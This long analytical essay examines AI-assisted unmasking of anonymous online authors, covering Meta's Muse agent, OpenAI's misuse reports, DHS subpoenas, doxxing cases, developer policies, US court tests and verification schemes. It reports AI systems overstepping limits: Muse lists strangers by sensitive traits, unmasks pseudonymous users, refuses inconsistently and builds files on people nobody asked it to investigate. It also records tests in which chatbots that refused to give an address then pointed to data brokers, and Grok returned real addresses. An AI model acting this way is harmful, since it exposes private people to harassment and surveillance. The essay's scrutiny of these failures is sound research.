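X's account-location feature makes mistakes. It placed Motasem Dalloul, a journalist in Gaza, in Poland. Critics accused him of faking his reports, and he replied with a video of himself among ruined buildings. VPNs, foreign SIM cards and recent travel can all cause such errors. Users also shared supposed screenshots of the feature as evidence that the US Department of Homeland Security ran its account from Israel, which the department and X both denied. X soon removed one unreliable detail, the country of registration.

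An accurate country label can still mislead readers about who is behind an account, because an American may be working in Lagos and a foreign propagandist can hire somebody in Ohio. Showing a dissident's country may also be enough to attract police attention or contradict a cover story, although X lets users show a broader region instead.

Finding mislabelled accounts doesn't necessarily reduce their influence. X began displaying accounts' countries for almost everyone at once, which makes the effect hard to measure because no similar group of accounts went without the display. X could still compare accounts whose displayed country contradicted their profile with accounts of the same size and politics whose country matched. If the first group lost followers and reposts relative to the second, the display probably made a difference. Researchers would need to exclude accounts that left X or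 changed their profiles before readers had noticed the country.

### How to find out what a name adds

Researchers could test how naming affects readers without exposing anyone, by showing people the same misleading posts with different notices and measuring how many believe or share them. One group would see no notice. Another would read that a marketing firm runs the account for a foreign government. A third would also see the name of the firm's director, invented for the experiment, and a fourth would see the director's job and political connections instead of the name. If the description worked as well as the name, readers would have little need for the latter. The experiment should also include lone authors, because no firm or government backs them and a name may tell readers more.

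Testing whether authors stop is harder, because nobody should publish real people's names at random. Platforms could instead compare operations in which outsiders learned only the firm's name with similar ones in which a court or government later named the staff. They would have to include the same operators' activity under new accounts and on other services, because otherwise an operator who changed usernames would look like one who had quit.

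With the sanctions of November 2026, the EU has now named 24 employees of the Social Design Agency, which Rid estimated had a little more than 100 staff. If another leak reveals who still works there in 2027, researchers could check whether the named employees left sooner than unnamed colleagues with similar jobs. The EU probably chose people with important roles, who may be the least likely to leave, so the comparison should also include how long each group usually stayed before the sanctions.

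If the agency had to pay new recruits more, took longer to find them, or produced less, that would be a better sign of deterrence than departures alone, because the agency could replace people who left. Researchers should track these measures for at least a year, since Doppelganger was posting again within days of the British sanctions.

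## Who else would be unmasked

The benefits of naming people who spread disinformation have to be weighed against other uses of the same tools. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025), a case study from its October report on misuse, includes two requests to ChatGPT from users apparently linked to Chinese government entities. One was to identify who funded an X account that criticised the Chinese government, and the other was to identify who had organised a petition in Mongolia.

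ChatGPT returned only publicly available information, which did not identify the account's funders or the petition's organisers. OpenAI banned both users but did not say that the model had refused to help. If the model searched and found nothing, the organisers stayed anonymous because they were hard to find, and a stronger model might have found them. Either user could also have called the target disinformation, as some governments do with their critics.

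OpenAI banned two more users who wanted help with proposals for surveillance tools. One described a "probe" that could scan X, Facebook, Reddit and other sites for what the user called extremist speech, and for ethnic, religious and political content. The other, who probably had government connections, wanted to compare transport bookings with police records to get early warning of travel by "high-risk" people connected with the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China. OpenAI couldn't confirm that anyone had used either tool.

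OpenAI picked these cases from the accounts it had caught and calls them "a limited snapshot". They show that people close to a government make such requests, but not how often they do. More careful officials would presumably avoid an American company's chatbot for this.

### The Muse test

Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails, book trips and fill in forms, on 8 September 2026. Within weeks, journalists at Hunterbrook, an American newsroom, spent two days testing whether it would also find strangers for them. SecurityLab reports that they asked for members of many different groups, including:

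- undocumented immigrants
- transgender teachers in public schools
- election workers
- Iranian dissidents
- ICE agents
- serving US Navy sailors, and military families about to move house
- women who had written about ordering abortion pills in states with bans
- protesters, and supporters of Israel and of Palestine.

Muse returned between 10 and 100 accounts per request. It drew on posts, comments, profile descriptions, and current and former usernames on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It sometimes added a full name or an employer from a web search.

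The journalists separately tested whether Muse could identify the owners of obscure and pseudonymous accounts. It named one person whom news reports had kept anonymous for fear of persecution. It also connected several pseudonymous accounts to a single owner and matched a private Instagram profile to a real person by combining the username with information from the open web. Muse sometimes refused because of the risk of profiling or harassment, but not consistently.

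Most of the identification experiments began with one account or one person. Hunterbrook's group searches began with a trait, so the user didn't need to have anyone in mind. In the polling-place example, an election official might ask a model who was lying about the vote, but someone who believed the lie could use Muse to look for election workers to blame.

Some of the people on these lists may not have belonged to the group, so a list of 100 accounts may contain fewer than 100 correct identifications. The lists could harm misidentified people too. A teacher whom Muse wrongly lists as transgender could receive the same threats as one who is.

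Muse can also search Facebook and Instagram much better than other companies' assistants can, because Meta offers them no general interface for searching its users' posts. Old comments there were protected by being hard to find, and Muse removes much of that protection.

Meta's terms prohibit people from using its AI services to violate privacy or carry out surveillance, but the rule works only if users obey it or Meta catches those who don't. Meta said at launch that it had designed Muse with safety and privacy in mind. Each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine, and a second agent, Sentinel, controls its internet access and must ask permission before sensitive actions. As SecurityLab points out, these measures mainly protect the person using Muse, so they do little for the stranger that person is searching for.

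Muse also collects information about people nobody has asked it to investigate. SecurityLab reports that WIRED examined internal instructions for Muse to create a page for each person in its user's life. About once an hour, Muse updates these pages with details such as where people live and work, important dates, and how close they are to the user. These people may never have used Muse. A friend's agent may therefore hold a file on someone who posts under a pseudonym, though this isn't deanonymization, since the user already knows the person.

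On 23 November 2026 Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, announced a multi-state investigation into Meta. MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026) reports that the investigation followed claims that Muse profiles its users and may have shown people other users' personal details, including bank balances. Knudsen's office sent Meta a civil investigative demand, a formal request for documents that can come before a lawsuit, and gave the company 30 days to respond.

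Hunterbrook's journalists were testing Muse, so their test shows what Muse would do for a stalker but not how many stalkers have used it. The test is still more worrying than the OpenAI cases, because Muse found people and ChatGPT apparently didn't.

### Government demands for names

A government with power over a platform can get users' names without AI. In 2025 and 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security, which includes Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), sent technology companies hundreds of administrative subpoenas for information about social media accounts that criticised ICE or tracked its agents. The department issues these demands for records itself, without a judge's approval.

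Frenkel and Isaac (2026) reported in *The New York Times* that DHS had previously used these subpoenas sparingly, mainly to find the people behind accounts involved in serious crimes such as child trafficking. The figure of "hundreds" came from four government officials and technology employees. *DHS Collecting Big Tech Users' Personal Data, Issuing Subpoenas For ICE-Related Criticism* (2026), a Military.com article, says the companies corroborated the reports.

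The subpoenas asked for names, email addresses, phone numbers and other identifying details. Some of the accounts had only criticised ICE, while others posted the locations of its agents in English and Spanish, according to IBTimes UK's *DHS Sends Subpoenas to Google, Meta, Reddit, and Discord*. The government can argue that posting locations puts agents in danger, but it has no such argument for identifying people who only criticised ICE. Particle.news' *DHS Sends Hundreds of Tech Subpoenas to Identify ICE Critics Online* reports that DHS has defended the demands by saying it has broad authority to issue administrative subpoenas.

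Google, Meta and Reddit complied with some of the requests. The Daily Beast's *DHS Orders Tech Giants to Unmask Anti-ICE Accounts* reports that some companies first alerted the users and gave them 10 to 14 days to respond. If a company refuses, DHS has to drop the demand or ask a court to enforce it.

Notifying users of a demand for their identity can make a big difference, because they can then challenge it. In September 2025 DHS demanded that Meta identify the people behind Instagram accounts that had posted about ICE raids in California. DHS withdrew the demands after they were challenged in court. This protected the users, but it also meant that the court never ruled on whether the demands were lawful.

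According to an open letter from EFF, an American digital-rights group, DHS subpoenaed Google in April 2025 to help it locate one of the company's users, a Cornell University doctoral student on a student visa. EFF thinks DHS probably targeted him because he had briefly attended a protest the year before. Google complied without giving him a chance to challenge the subpoena first. The company promises users prior notice, but EFF says it sometimes breaks that promise to avoid delay.

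Someone who successfully resists a demand may still not feel safe. In *Doe v. DHS*, a 2026 case in California, the man challenging the demand told the court he had no confirmation that DHS had made no other demands or that it wouldn't investigate him later. His lawyers knew of five such cases, including his own, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS uses administrative subpoenas to obtain personal data from critics*.

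None of this required a chatbot, but the legal process protected some of the users in ways a chatbot wouldn't. A subpoena leaves a record at the company, and a user who hears about it in time can challenge it in court. If an official pasted the same Instagram posts into an AI model and got a name, the account's owner would get no notice and have nothing to challenge. Stronger limits on subpoenas would therefore give officials more reason to try AI.

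### Harassment after exposure

People without official power also look for targets. The Intercept's *How right wing extremists stalk dox and harass their enemies* (2017) described online discussions in which far-right users planned whom to dox. They suggested journalists, leaders of activist groups and "Marxist professors". One user singled out a journalist over an op-ed, another wanted to start mapping out liberal university teachers, and the group discussed a 22-year-old student whose shirt had offended them.

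Several of these people worked under their own names, so the users mostly wanted addresses and other personal details. But a project to map liberal teachers searches for people by trait, similar to the searches Hunterbrook tried. In 2017 it would have needed volunteers to spend weeks going through staff pages and social media profiles. An agent like Muse could produce a first list in one request.

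Harassers can act on very little information. Recorded Future (2024), which sells intelligence on security threats, judged that violent extremists "almost certainly" need only basic details, such as a home address, email address or phone number, to go on to physical or online threats. The company has a commercial interest in its customers taking such threats seriously, but the judgment is plausible, since a single search for someone's real name may turn up their address.

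The law doesn't always help people who are publicly named. In Stanford CIS's *Pro-Trump group wages campaign to purge “subversive” federal workers*, the privacy scholar Danielle Citron discussed websites that listed government employees as disloyal. She said the sites were close to illegal but didn't break the law, and thought their makers meant to silence people and inspire others to hurt them.

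A recent case at Cornell, unrelated to the doctoral student's, shows how far exposure can spread. In September 2026, a sexual assault case known as the "Cornell Seven" became national news in the United States. Ruby Cramer wrote about the aftermath in *The New Yorker* that October, and *The Doxing of Jane Doe* (Darby, 2026) summarises and quotes the article. People doxxed the accused men and their accuser, known as Jane Doe. The person who doxxed her was then doxxed too, as were people with no connection to the case.

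Someone had leaked Jane Doe's phone number and address. A man phoned and said he would probably come to her house and shoot. While police officers were at the house, a caller told emergency services that he had a rifle and was going to kill everyone inside. Later callers said the house was on fire and that they had explosives. Hundreds of unread messages piled up on her phone. The next day, her lawyer said, she began taping paper over the windows.

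Some of her defenders went looking for the people who had exposed her. On 4 October the newsletter Dissent in Bloom (2026) published a partly redacted post about someone who had shared her photograph, with a warning that everyone who had doxxed her "can be found". The writer presumably saw this as holding a wrongdoer to account, and many of those who expose people who write disinformation see their own work the same way.

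The Cornell case shows how little control the first person to publish a name has over what follows. It wasn't about disinformation, and it was too prominent to show what usually happens to people whose names come out. Leaking a phone number doesn't require AI, but AI could speed up each round, because readers who want revenge on an anonymous poster could ask a model who it was. They probably wouldn't check the answer as carefully as a newsroom would, so more of the people drawn in would be bystanders.

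### Whether refusal only disarms the public

The accountability side has a serious reply, which is that if ChatGPT refused to identify anyone, reporters and voters would lose a tool while the institutions they are trying to watch would lose very little. DHS could still demand names from Google, and Meta could still search everything its users post. *AI Company Lets Cops Pinpoint Specific Houses* (Cox, 2026) reports that American police can use Raven, formerly called GeoSpy, an AI tool that can work out which Airbnb or Zillow property appears in a single interior photograph.

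This argument has some force because Meta gave the government the names of some of ICE's critics but has stopped critics from sharing the names of ICE's agents. Meta now blocks Facebook and Instagram users from linking to ICE List, a website that publishes information about people it identifies as employees of the immigration agencies, with the stated aim of holding officials accountable. Meta blocks the links because its policies prohibit sharing personally identifiable information, according to TheWrap's *Meta Blocks Instagram and Facebook Users From Posting 'ICE List'*. It had also removed a large Facebook page used to identify agents in Chicago.

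WORLD's *Justice Department, Meta crack down on doxxing ICE agents* reports the government's argument that people identify agents to intimidate them, and that the details they share can include home addresses and information about families. This is a fair concern, and amateurs also get names wrong, as they did with the Missouri gun-shop owner. But the same concerns apply to identifying the government's critics.

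The reply is strongest when a government can compel the platform to hand over its records. An American who criticises ICE on Instagram gains little protection from a chatbot's refusal to identify them if DHS can get the account's phone number from Meta.

It works much less well for governments without that power. China can't subpoena X as DHS can, which may be why someone apparently linked to the Chinese state asked ChatGPT about an X account. Iran is in the same position with dissidents who live abroad and post on American platforms. Public posts may be among the best evidence these governments have, and a model that can connect those posts to a person gives officials an identification that would otherwise require hacking, informants or many hours of work.

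A refusal would also keep the tool from people likely to misuse it, such as an abusive former partner, an employer trying to find out which employee is complaining online, or the far-right users who wanted to identify liberal teachers.

In a copy of The Verge's *AI agents unmask anonymous online accounts*, Daniel Paleka, who worked on the deanonymization experiments, says a human investigator could in principle have found everything the model found. But his co-author Simon Lermen warns that low costs could make a wider range of people able and willing to try to unmask accounts.

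The reply therefore shows that refusal can't protect people from a government that already has their records, and that refusal would also hurt reporters. It doesn't show that refusal mostly hurts the public, because many of the people who would lose the tool are a danger to the rest of the public. Someone would have to count the requests to know whether these people outnumber the others who would lose it.

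### Who could count the requests

AI companies hold most of the relevant records. OpenAI has already published an estimate that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it for scams. A similar estimate for requests to identify anonymous authors would be a good start.

It would also be harder to produce. A person who asks whether a text message is a scam has more or less stated their purpose, but a reporter and a stalker can ask who runs an account in the same words. OpenAI says that much of the misuse it finds falls into a "gray zone", where a prompt could be innocent or abusive depending on context, so it looks for patterns in a user's behavior over time. For example, asking about one fake news site and its registration looks different from asking about the same woman every night for a month.

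No single organisation has all the records needed:

| Question | Records that would help answer it | Who holds them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whom do people ask models to identify? | A sample of conversations, sorted by target: companies, large accounts, private individuals | AI companies |
| Who is asking? | Account details, any verified employer, earlier requests | AI companies |
| How often does the model give the right name? | The model's answers, and who really owns the accounts | AI companies; platforms |
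| What happens to the people named? | Reports of harassment, threats and hoax emergency calls | Platforms, police and the people themselves |
| How often do governments go straight to the platform? | Legal demands by type, with the number challenged and withdrawn | Platforms and government agencies |

Companies already publish how many legal demands they receive. EFF complains that they don't break the numbers out by type, so outsiders can't tell how many were subpoenas DHS signed itself and how many were warrants a judge approved.

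Meta could learn more than most companies, because it holds both Muse's conversations and the reports of abuse on its own social networks. It could check whether accounts that Muse listed for a stranger received more abusive messages in the following weeks than similar accounts it hadn't listed. The Montana investigation may not produce this information. The state asked for documents on the profile pages, minors' use of Muse, how well its age checks work and how Meta uses data from Muse users. None of those subjects directly covers how often people use Muse to find strangers.

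The balance of benefit and harm depends on how often the model succeeds as well as on what people ask for, because some targets are easier to find than others. Suppose that of 1,000 requests a company examined, 750 came from people trying to expose fake news sites and 250 came from people trying to find a private individual they meant to harass. If the model found the organisation behind a fake site 20 percent of the time and the private individual 50 percent of the time, it would have given 150 useful answers and 125 dangerous ones, a much closer ratio than the three to one among requests.

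These numbers are invented, but real ones could easily follow the same pattern, since models seem to be best at identifying people who write about their own lives. Identifying one Iranian dissident for the wrong person could also do more harm than exposing a hundred spam sites would do good.

Studying this would itself mean examining private conversations, including some from reporters protecting their sources. A company could have software sort the conversations, let an outside auditor check a small sample with names removed, and publish only the totals. Those totals should include refusals, and how many of them went to users backed by a verified newsroom or election office. If companies counted only the misuse they caught, the figures would omit the harm done by turning reporters away.

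## Which requests a model should help with

Even a company that knew exactly how often people had misused its model would need a test for deciding how the model should treat the next request. The test has to work in the middle of a conversation, when the model often knows only what the user has typed. Several developers have published rules that imply such a test. American courts have been deciding when to unmask anonymous internet users for about 25 years, and they require much more than those rules do.

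### What developers allow

Anthropic's rules for its model Claude depend mainly on the user's purpose. The company's *Usage Policy* forbids using Claude to identify, unmask or locate someone from anonymous or pseudonymous activity "in order to harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm to the target". The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. The policy makes an exception for journalism, content moderation and authorised security research, as long as they don't serve a forbidden purpose. It would therefore allow a fact-checker to ask Claude who ran the Amuse account, but would not allow the neighbour with a grudge to ask who wrote the polling-place posts.

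The exception is less clear for long investigations. Anthropic also forbids people to track someone without consent by monitoring their online activities, whatever the purpose, even if they only analyse data they already have. The policy exempts journalism only if reporters don't use it for "the purposes prohibited above", and tracking is prohibited there. Byline Times analysed almost 300,000 posts for its Habibi investigation. A newsroom that did the same with Claude would have to guess whether it was breaking the rules. Anthropic probably means to allow such work, since the exception would otherwise be of little use to investigative reporters.

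Anthropic's guidance on agents adds to the uncertainty. *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* prohibits using agents to track people's online activities "without notification or consent", to build profiles from sensitive characteristics, or to use facial recognition websites. It mentions no exception for journalism. But the *Usage policy update* (2025), which introduced the guidance, says it doesn't replace the main policy, so the main policy's exception presumably still applies.

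OpenAI's rules have depended more on the kind of information a user wants. The company's *Model Spec* (2025), a public rulebook for its models, told them not to give out private or sensitive information about people "even if the information is available somewhere online". What counted as private depended partly on context. For example, a model could give a user the phone number of the mayor's office but not the mayor's mobile number. OpenAI allowed no "good cause" exception, even for research that looked legitimate. A model could reorganise private information that a user supplied, but it wasn't supposed to infer anything missing. So a reporter could have had ChatGPT sort a leaked client list but not fill in a blank name. The privacy rule didn't mention anonymous authors, so a model had to judge whether the link between an account and its owner was private.

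On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the rulebook for its models, around five values, including minimising harm. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that models need good judgment for situations their instructions don't explicitly cover. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found that the company's red lines, which include mass surveillance, hadn't changed. The new version puts more emphasis on "exposing private personal information" as a reason for rules that users can't override. Requests to identify who wrote anonymous disinformation are hard cases, and Mowshowitz complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't help with hard cases.

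Models don't always follow these rules. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new version of the rulebook. In OpenAI's earlier tests, GPT-5.4 Thinking complied with the rulebook 87 percent of the time, but that figure covers everything from tone to safety and may not apply to privacy.

Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, revised in December 2024, bans tracking or monitoring people without their consent. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work, or where the benefit to the public substantially outweighs the harm. Investigative reporting could qualify, but a reporter can't be sure in advance. Meta's general AI terms ban surveillance, and its licence for the downloadable Llama 4 models also forbids inferring private information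 about someone's identity unless the user has a legal right to do so. xAI, which makes Grok, told users in its January 2025 policy not to violate anyone's privacy. Neither the Llama licence nor xAI's policy makes an exception for journalism.

A rule based on the user's purpose lets a model help reporters, but the model usually can't verify that purpose. Users would find it harder to get around a rule based on the kind of information requested, but that rule would block reporters as well as stalkers.

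### Asking chatbots for a home address

In *Dear Chatbots*, written for the American privacy group EPIC, Sherman (2026) asked Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI for "someone's home address", and all four refused. Sherman then asked Gemini and ChatGPT where else to look. Gemini named four people-search websites and suggested property-tax maps, voter rolls and court records. ChatGPT at first described only types of sources, but when Sherman asked for the top ten data brokers (companies that collect and sell personal information), it named them.

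Sherman describes a test by the technology site Futurism in which Grok was far less cautious. Reporters gave Grok the names of 33 people who weren't public figures, and it returned correct, current home addresses for at least ten of them.

Sherman didn't ask about a real person or try to trick the chatbots, and newer models have replaced most of the ones in the test, so the results can't show how well today's chatbots protect a particular person. Sherman acknowledges that a search engine can also lead someone to a data broker. But the refusals by Gemini and ChatGPT did little good if the next question produced a list of places to find the same information.

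ChatGPT also offered to help work out whether Sherman's reason for wanting an address was "appropriate and legal". OpenAI's rulebook at the time prohibited models from ever asking about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse. A good argument for that rule is that a stalker can easily claim to be delivering legal papers. Courts can demand evidence instead of relying on such claims.

### How courts decide whether to unmask someone

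Someone who wants to sue an anonymous author usually has to ask a court to make a platform reveal the author's name. Because *McIntyre* and other American cases protect anonymous speech, judges don't simply grant these requests. The best-known test comes from *Dendrite International v. Doe*, which a New Jersey appeals court decided in 2001. Dendrite supplied software to drug companies. It wanted Yahoo to identify a message-board user who had accused it of changing how it recorded revenue. The court set out five steps:

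1. The company must try to notify the author, for instance by posting on the same message board, and allow time for a response.
2. It must identify the exact statements it objects to.
3. It must show that it has a valid legal claim.
4. It must produce evidence for each part of that claim.
5. The judge then weighs the author's right to speak anonymously against the strength of the case and the need for the name.

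Dendrite lost because it hadn't shown that the posts had harmed it.

In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), Delaware's Supreme Court simplified the test. Patrick Cahill, a town councilman, wanted to identify someone who had called him paranoid and mentally unfit on a local blog. The court kept the requirement to notify the author and required enough evidence for the claim to survive a request to dismiss it before trial. It dropped the separate weighing of interests because it thought the evidence requirement already covered this. Cahill lost because the court thought no reasonable reader would take the posts as statements of fact.

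A public official who sues for defamation in America must eventually prove that the author knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth. The Delaware court exempted officials from providing evidence of this before unmasking an author, because it is very hard to prove what someone knew without knowing who they are. An AI model faces the same difficulty, so if it required proof of intent before helping to name someone, it would hardly ever help. Without that proof, it will sometimes help to expose people who made honest mistakes. It can at least require evidence that a statement is false and harmful, and avoid calling the author a liar.

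Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, anyone who collects information about a person from other sources must normally tell that person. But Article 85 requires EU countries to make exemptions for journalism where these are necessary to reconcile privacy with free expression. The EU's top court has interpreted journalism broadly. In 2019, it held that a Latvian man who filmed police officers at a station and put the video on YouTube might qualify, although he wasn't a professional journalist, if his only aim was to inform the public. The exemption therefore depends on what someone is doing, not who employs them. It frees an investigator who qualifies from some data-protection rules, but it doesn't oblige an AI company to help.

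### What a model can and cannot copy

A model can follow the parts of the courts' test that depend on documents. It can ask for the exact posts and compare them with the official list of polling places. To judge whether naming the author is necessary, it can ask what the name would add once voters have a correction and the posts have been reported to the platform. It can keep its answer proportionate by naming only an organisation or by leaving out irrelevant details, such as someone's ancestry. The polling-place posts easily pass the first check, but the case that naming their author is necessary is weaker.

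Notice is much harder to ensure, since a model can't make its user contact the author first. Anthropic's policy requires something like notice in a few areas. For example, an employer who relied on Claude's recommendation to dismiss a worker would have to tell the worker that AI had played a part, but the policy has no similar rule for someone who publishes a name Claude suggested. Notice can also give a propagandist time to delete evidence, although an investigator can save the pages first.

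Nobody in the conversation speaks for the suspected author, either. A developer could have a second model argue her side, and it might notice a weak inference. But it wouldn't know whether she had sold the account or someone had stolen her photograph, which she might easily explain if asked.

An appeal would achieve little after the user had read the name. The company could correct its model's answer or ban the user, but the user would still know the name. Lying is also riskier in court, where a false statement under oath is a crime, while a user who gives a chatbot forged screenshots probably risks only losing an account.

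Reporters also name people without a judge's permission, but a good newsroom provides some of the safeguards a court would. It asks the person it plans to name for a reply, an editor or lawyer challenges the evidence, and the person can demand a correction or sue. Whether a model should help therefore depends a good deal on what the user will do with the answer.

### One request from five people

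Suppose the polling-place account has also falsely accused a named poll worker of locking voters out. Five people give a model the posts and ask who runs the account. If the model could find useful evidence, reasonable responses might look like this:

| Who asks | Explain methods | Link accounts | Identify an organisation | Name a person | Locate a person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unverified user | Yes, in general terms | Describe the pattern | Yes, unless it is really one person | No | No |
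| Verified newsroom | Yes | Yes | Yes | As a lead to check | No |
| Platform's safety team | Yes | Yes | Yes | Seldom | No |
| Government office | Yes, in general terms | Only accounts spreading the false notice | Yes, with evidence of coordination | Through a court | Through a court |
| Defamed poll worker | Yes | To support a complaint | Yes, with the evidence | Through a court | Through a court |

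An unverified user might be a worried voter, a freelance reporter or a neighbour with a grudge. Explaining how investigators trace accounts helps the voter and the reporter investigate for themselves. It also helps the neighbour, but he could find a similar guide with a search engine. If twenty accounts have posted the same sentence, voters benefit from knowing that someone may be coordinating the lie. Some of those accounts may belong to residents who believed it, so the model should describe the pattern without listing personal accounts. Identifying a marketing firm lets voters discount its posts, but a mistake on election morning could send angry people to an innocent firm. The model should therefore show its evidence and treat a one-person company as an individual.

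A name could be useful to the freelancer, whose work European law might well count as journalism, and a refusal would be a real loss to them. But the model can't tell the freelancer from the neighbour, and perhaps neither has anyone to catch a mistake. The freelancer might want an address to deliver a request for comment, but they can message the account instead, which doesn't risk showing the neighbour where someone lives.

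A verified newsroom has a much better claim to help. Its reporters probably know the methods already, but a model can explain an unfamiliar register or suggest a check they missed. The main drawback is that they may trust its advice too much. A model could save them weeks of work by linking accounts, though they would have to rule out copied website code and genuine supporters as explanations for the links. Finding the firm or campaign behind the posts gives reporters someone to question, but publicly accusing the wrong firm could be expensive for both the firm and the newsroom.

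Verifying that someone works for a newsroom doesn't show that their story is worth publishing. The author might be a teenager with 40 followers, or the reporter might be looking for a former partner. If the newsroom promises to seek a reply and have an editor review the evidence, the model could give it a private list of candidates with the evidence for and against each, including the possibility that none is right. Reporters sometimes visit homes to confirm an identity, as Taylor Lorenz did, but they can usually find a safer way to make contact. If a visit is necessary, they can look up the address themselves and take responsibility for using it.

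A model can help a platform's safety team most by linking accounts, which could reveal replacements for accounts the team has already removed. A wrong link could get an innocent user banned, but the platform, unlike a chatbot, can offer an appeal. Explaining attribution methods could help a small platform that has no specialists, provided it doesn't distract staff from the platform's own login records. Knowing which organisation runs the accounts lets the team ban all of that organisation's known accounts, even if the team doesn't have enough evidence to accuse it publicly.

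The platform's team seldom needs an author's name, because it can remove accounts that break its rules without one. A name might help it recognise a banned user who returns or report a serious threat to the police, but to get one from a model it would have to send users' private data to an outside AI company. If the police need to find someone quickly in an emergency, the platform's own records are a better starting point than a model's guess from public posts.

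A request from a government office could come from a county election official with two staff or from a police unit that hunts critics. General methods help the official preserve evidence and contact the platform, but the police could use the same methods against dissidents. Links between the accounts that posted the false notice help the official warn voters. The model should not map the wider network, which may include protesters who had nothing to do with the lie. Identifying a foreign contractor could support sanctions, but the "organisation" to be identified might equally be an opposition group or, as in the Mongolian case, the people behind a petition.

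Prosecutors may eventually need the author's name and address if posting false polling information is a crime. In a country with independent courts, they can ask for a warrant and get the platform's records, which are more reliable than a model's inference. A model that named the author would let them identify a suspect without a judge's approval. Anthropic forbids customers from using Claude to make or suggest decisions about whom to investigate or arrest, but it may adapt its restrictions in contracts with some government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. If such a contract permitted naming anonymous authors, the people affected would have no obvious way to find out.

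The poll worker has the strongest personal reason to want to know who wrote the posts, since they have damaged her reputation and she may sue. A model can explain how to save the posts, report them and find a lawyer, with little risk to anyone else. Linking accounts could show that one person is running a campaign against her, but it might lead her to blame a colleague whose posts look similar. If a firm is responsible, identifying it gives her someone to contact, although she may be too angry to notice if the evidence is weak.

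The poll worker's best way to learn the author's name is through a lawsuit like *Dendrite* or *Cahill*. The court procedure also protects authors from powerful people who claim defamation to unmask a critic, a tactic that a chatbot could not easily detect. Many poll workers can't afford a lawyer, but a model could reduce the cost by organising her evidence and preparing questions for a legal-aid office. If she needs an address to deliver legal papers, the court can order the platform to disclose the author's contact details or approve another way to deliver the papers.

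### Identity checks and approved access

Treating a newsroom differently from an unknown user requires some way to verify that the user is a newsroom. AI companies already give approved users access to restricted abilities in other fields. For example, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program let people apply to use Claude with adjusted safeguards. Anthropic mentions no equivalent for journalists.

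Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) describes two useful details of OpenAI's schemes. For GPT-6 Rosalind Research, a life-sciences model, OpenAI approves both the organisation and the individual users. In November 2026 it also offered approved organisations a tool for detecting child sexual abuse images. Organisations must apply, pass verification and complete training in how the programme works. The tool's scores help trained reviewers decide what to examine, but the reviewers still make the decisions. A tool for naming authors could likewise give reporters leads to check, with evidence attached.

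The comparison with cybersecurity has an important limit because anonymous authors almost never agree to an attempt to name them. Anthropic allows security testing on systems that the tester owns, with the owner's authorisation, or under an authorised programme for reporting flaws, so the company whose system is at risk can set conditions or refuse. A scheme for journalists would need a substitute for consent. It could require an editor to approve each search, state why the public needs the name and promise to seek a reply before publication. Outside auditors could check a sample of searches later.

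Those records would show which anonymous accounts a newsroom was investigating. This could expose its sources, and a government could demand the records from the AI company. To reduce this risk, the newsroom could keep the detailed records itself, while the company kept only a brief log and deleted it after a fixed period. This would make abuse harder to investigate, but the company would have much less for a government to seize.

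Identity checks also tend to favour large institutions. A freelancer or a three-person local news site may not have lawyers to complete the application, as a national newspaper does. Much good open-source investigation has started outside newsrooms. A scheme that required an employer would have excluded Eliot Higgins, who analysed videos of the Syrian war from his home in Leicester, without a media organisation, before he founded Bellingcat in 2014.

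Requiring a government press card would be worse, because officials could decide who was allowed to investigate them. In Turkey, where prosecutors use the disinformation law against reporters, the president's communications directorate issues the official cards. An AI company could instead accept references from several independent press groups and look at applicants' published work, including whether they correct their mistakes. This would be closer to the broad European idea of journalism, though a private company would decide who qualifies. Rejected applicants should at least get reasons and a chance to have someone else review the decision.

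Looser requirements would also make the scheme easier to infiltrate. Disinformation operators already run fake news sites with invented reporters, and some would probably apply. A history of published corrections is harder to fake than a website, as are references from people who have worked with the applicant, but a patient operation could produce both. Even a genuine journalist can misuse approved access. Harmful requests can look like ordinary tasks, such as summarising a stranger's posts and then ranking several CVs by how well they fit the summary.

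A company can limit the unfairness by requiring verification for only a few kinds of request. If the model helps everyone with general methods, analysing patterns of coordination and identifying large organisations, an unverified freelancer can still investigate much of an influence operation. Only help with naming individuals would require approval, and even approved users would have to find addresses themselves.

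## What level of capability should trigger restrictions

Asking newsrooms to apply for approval would waste time if the model could hardly ever identify an anonymous author. A developer could therefore let its model name authors without restriction until it became good enough at this to be dangerous. AI companies already handle a few other abilities this way by setting capability thresholds, which are measured levels of ability at which a developer's safeguards must change.

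### How a threshold works

The developer picks a harmful task, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and decides how good a model would have to be at it before existing safeguards became inadequate. It then tests each new model and, if the model reaches that threshold, has to add stronger protections before release. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from an AI governance research centre, describes how Anthropic's original policy matched each level of capability with required protections. Under that policy, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the protections in place in time.

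A threshold can take effect before anyone has shown that a model is dangerous. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on tests of its forthcoming Astra model, it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". Critical is the higher of the two levels in OpenAI's framework. But a threshold is useful only if the developer has decided what to do when a model reaches it. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, about the 2025 version, complained that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities.

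### What the safety frameworks cover

The main developers and the EU have published lists of the dangers they consider serious enough for this treatment. The Anthropic entry in the table comes from *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* in AGORA, a database of AI rules. "CBRN" means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Framework | Dangers it lists |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2024 | CBRN weapons; AI that does research and development on its own |
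| OpenAI, May 2026 | Cyberattacks, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control, among others |
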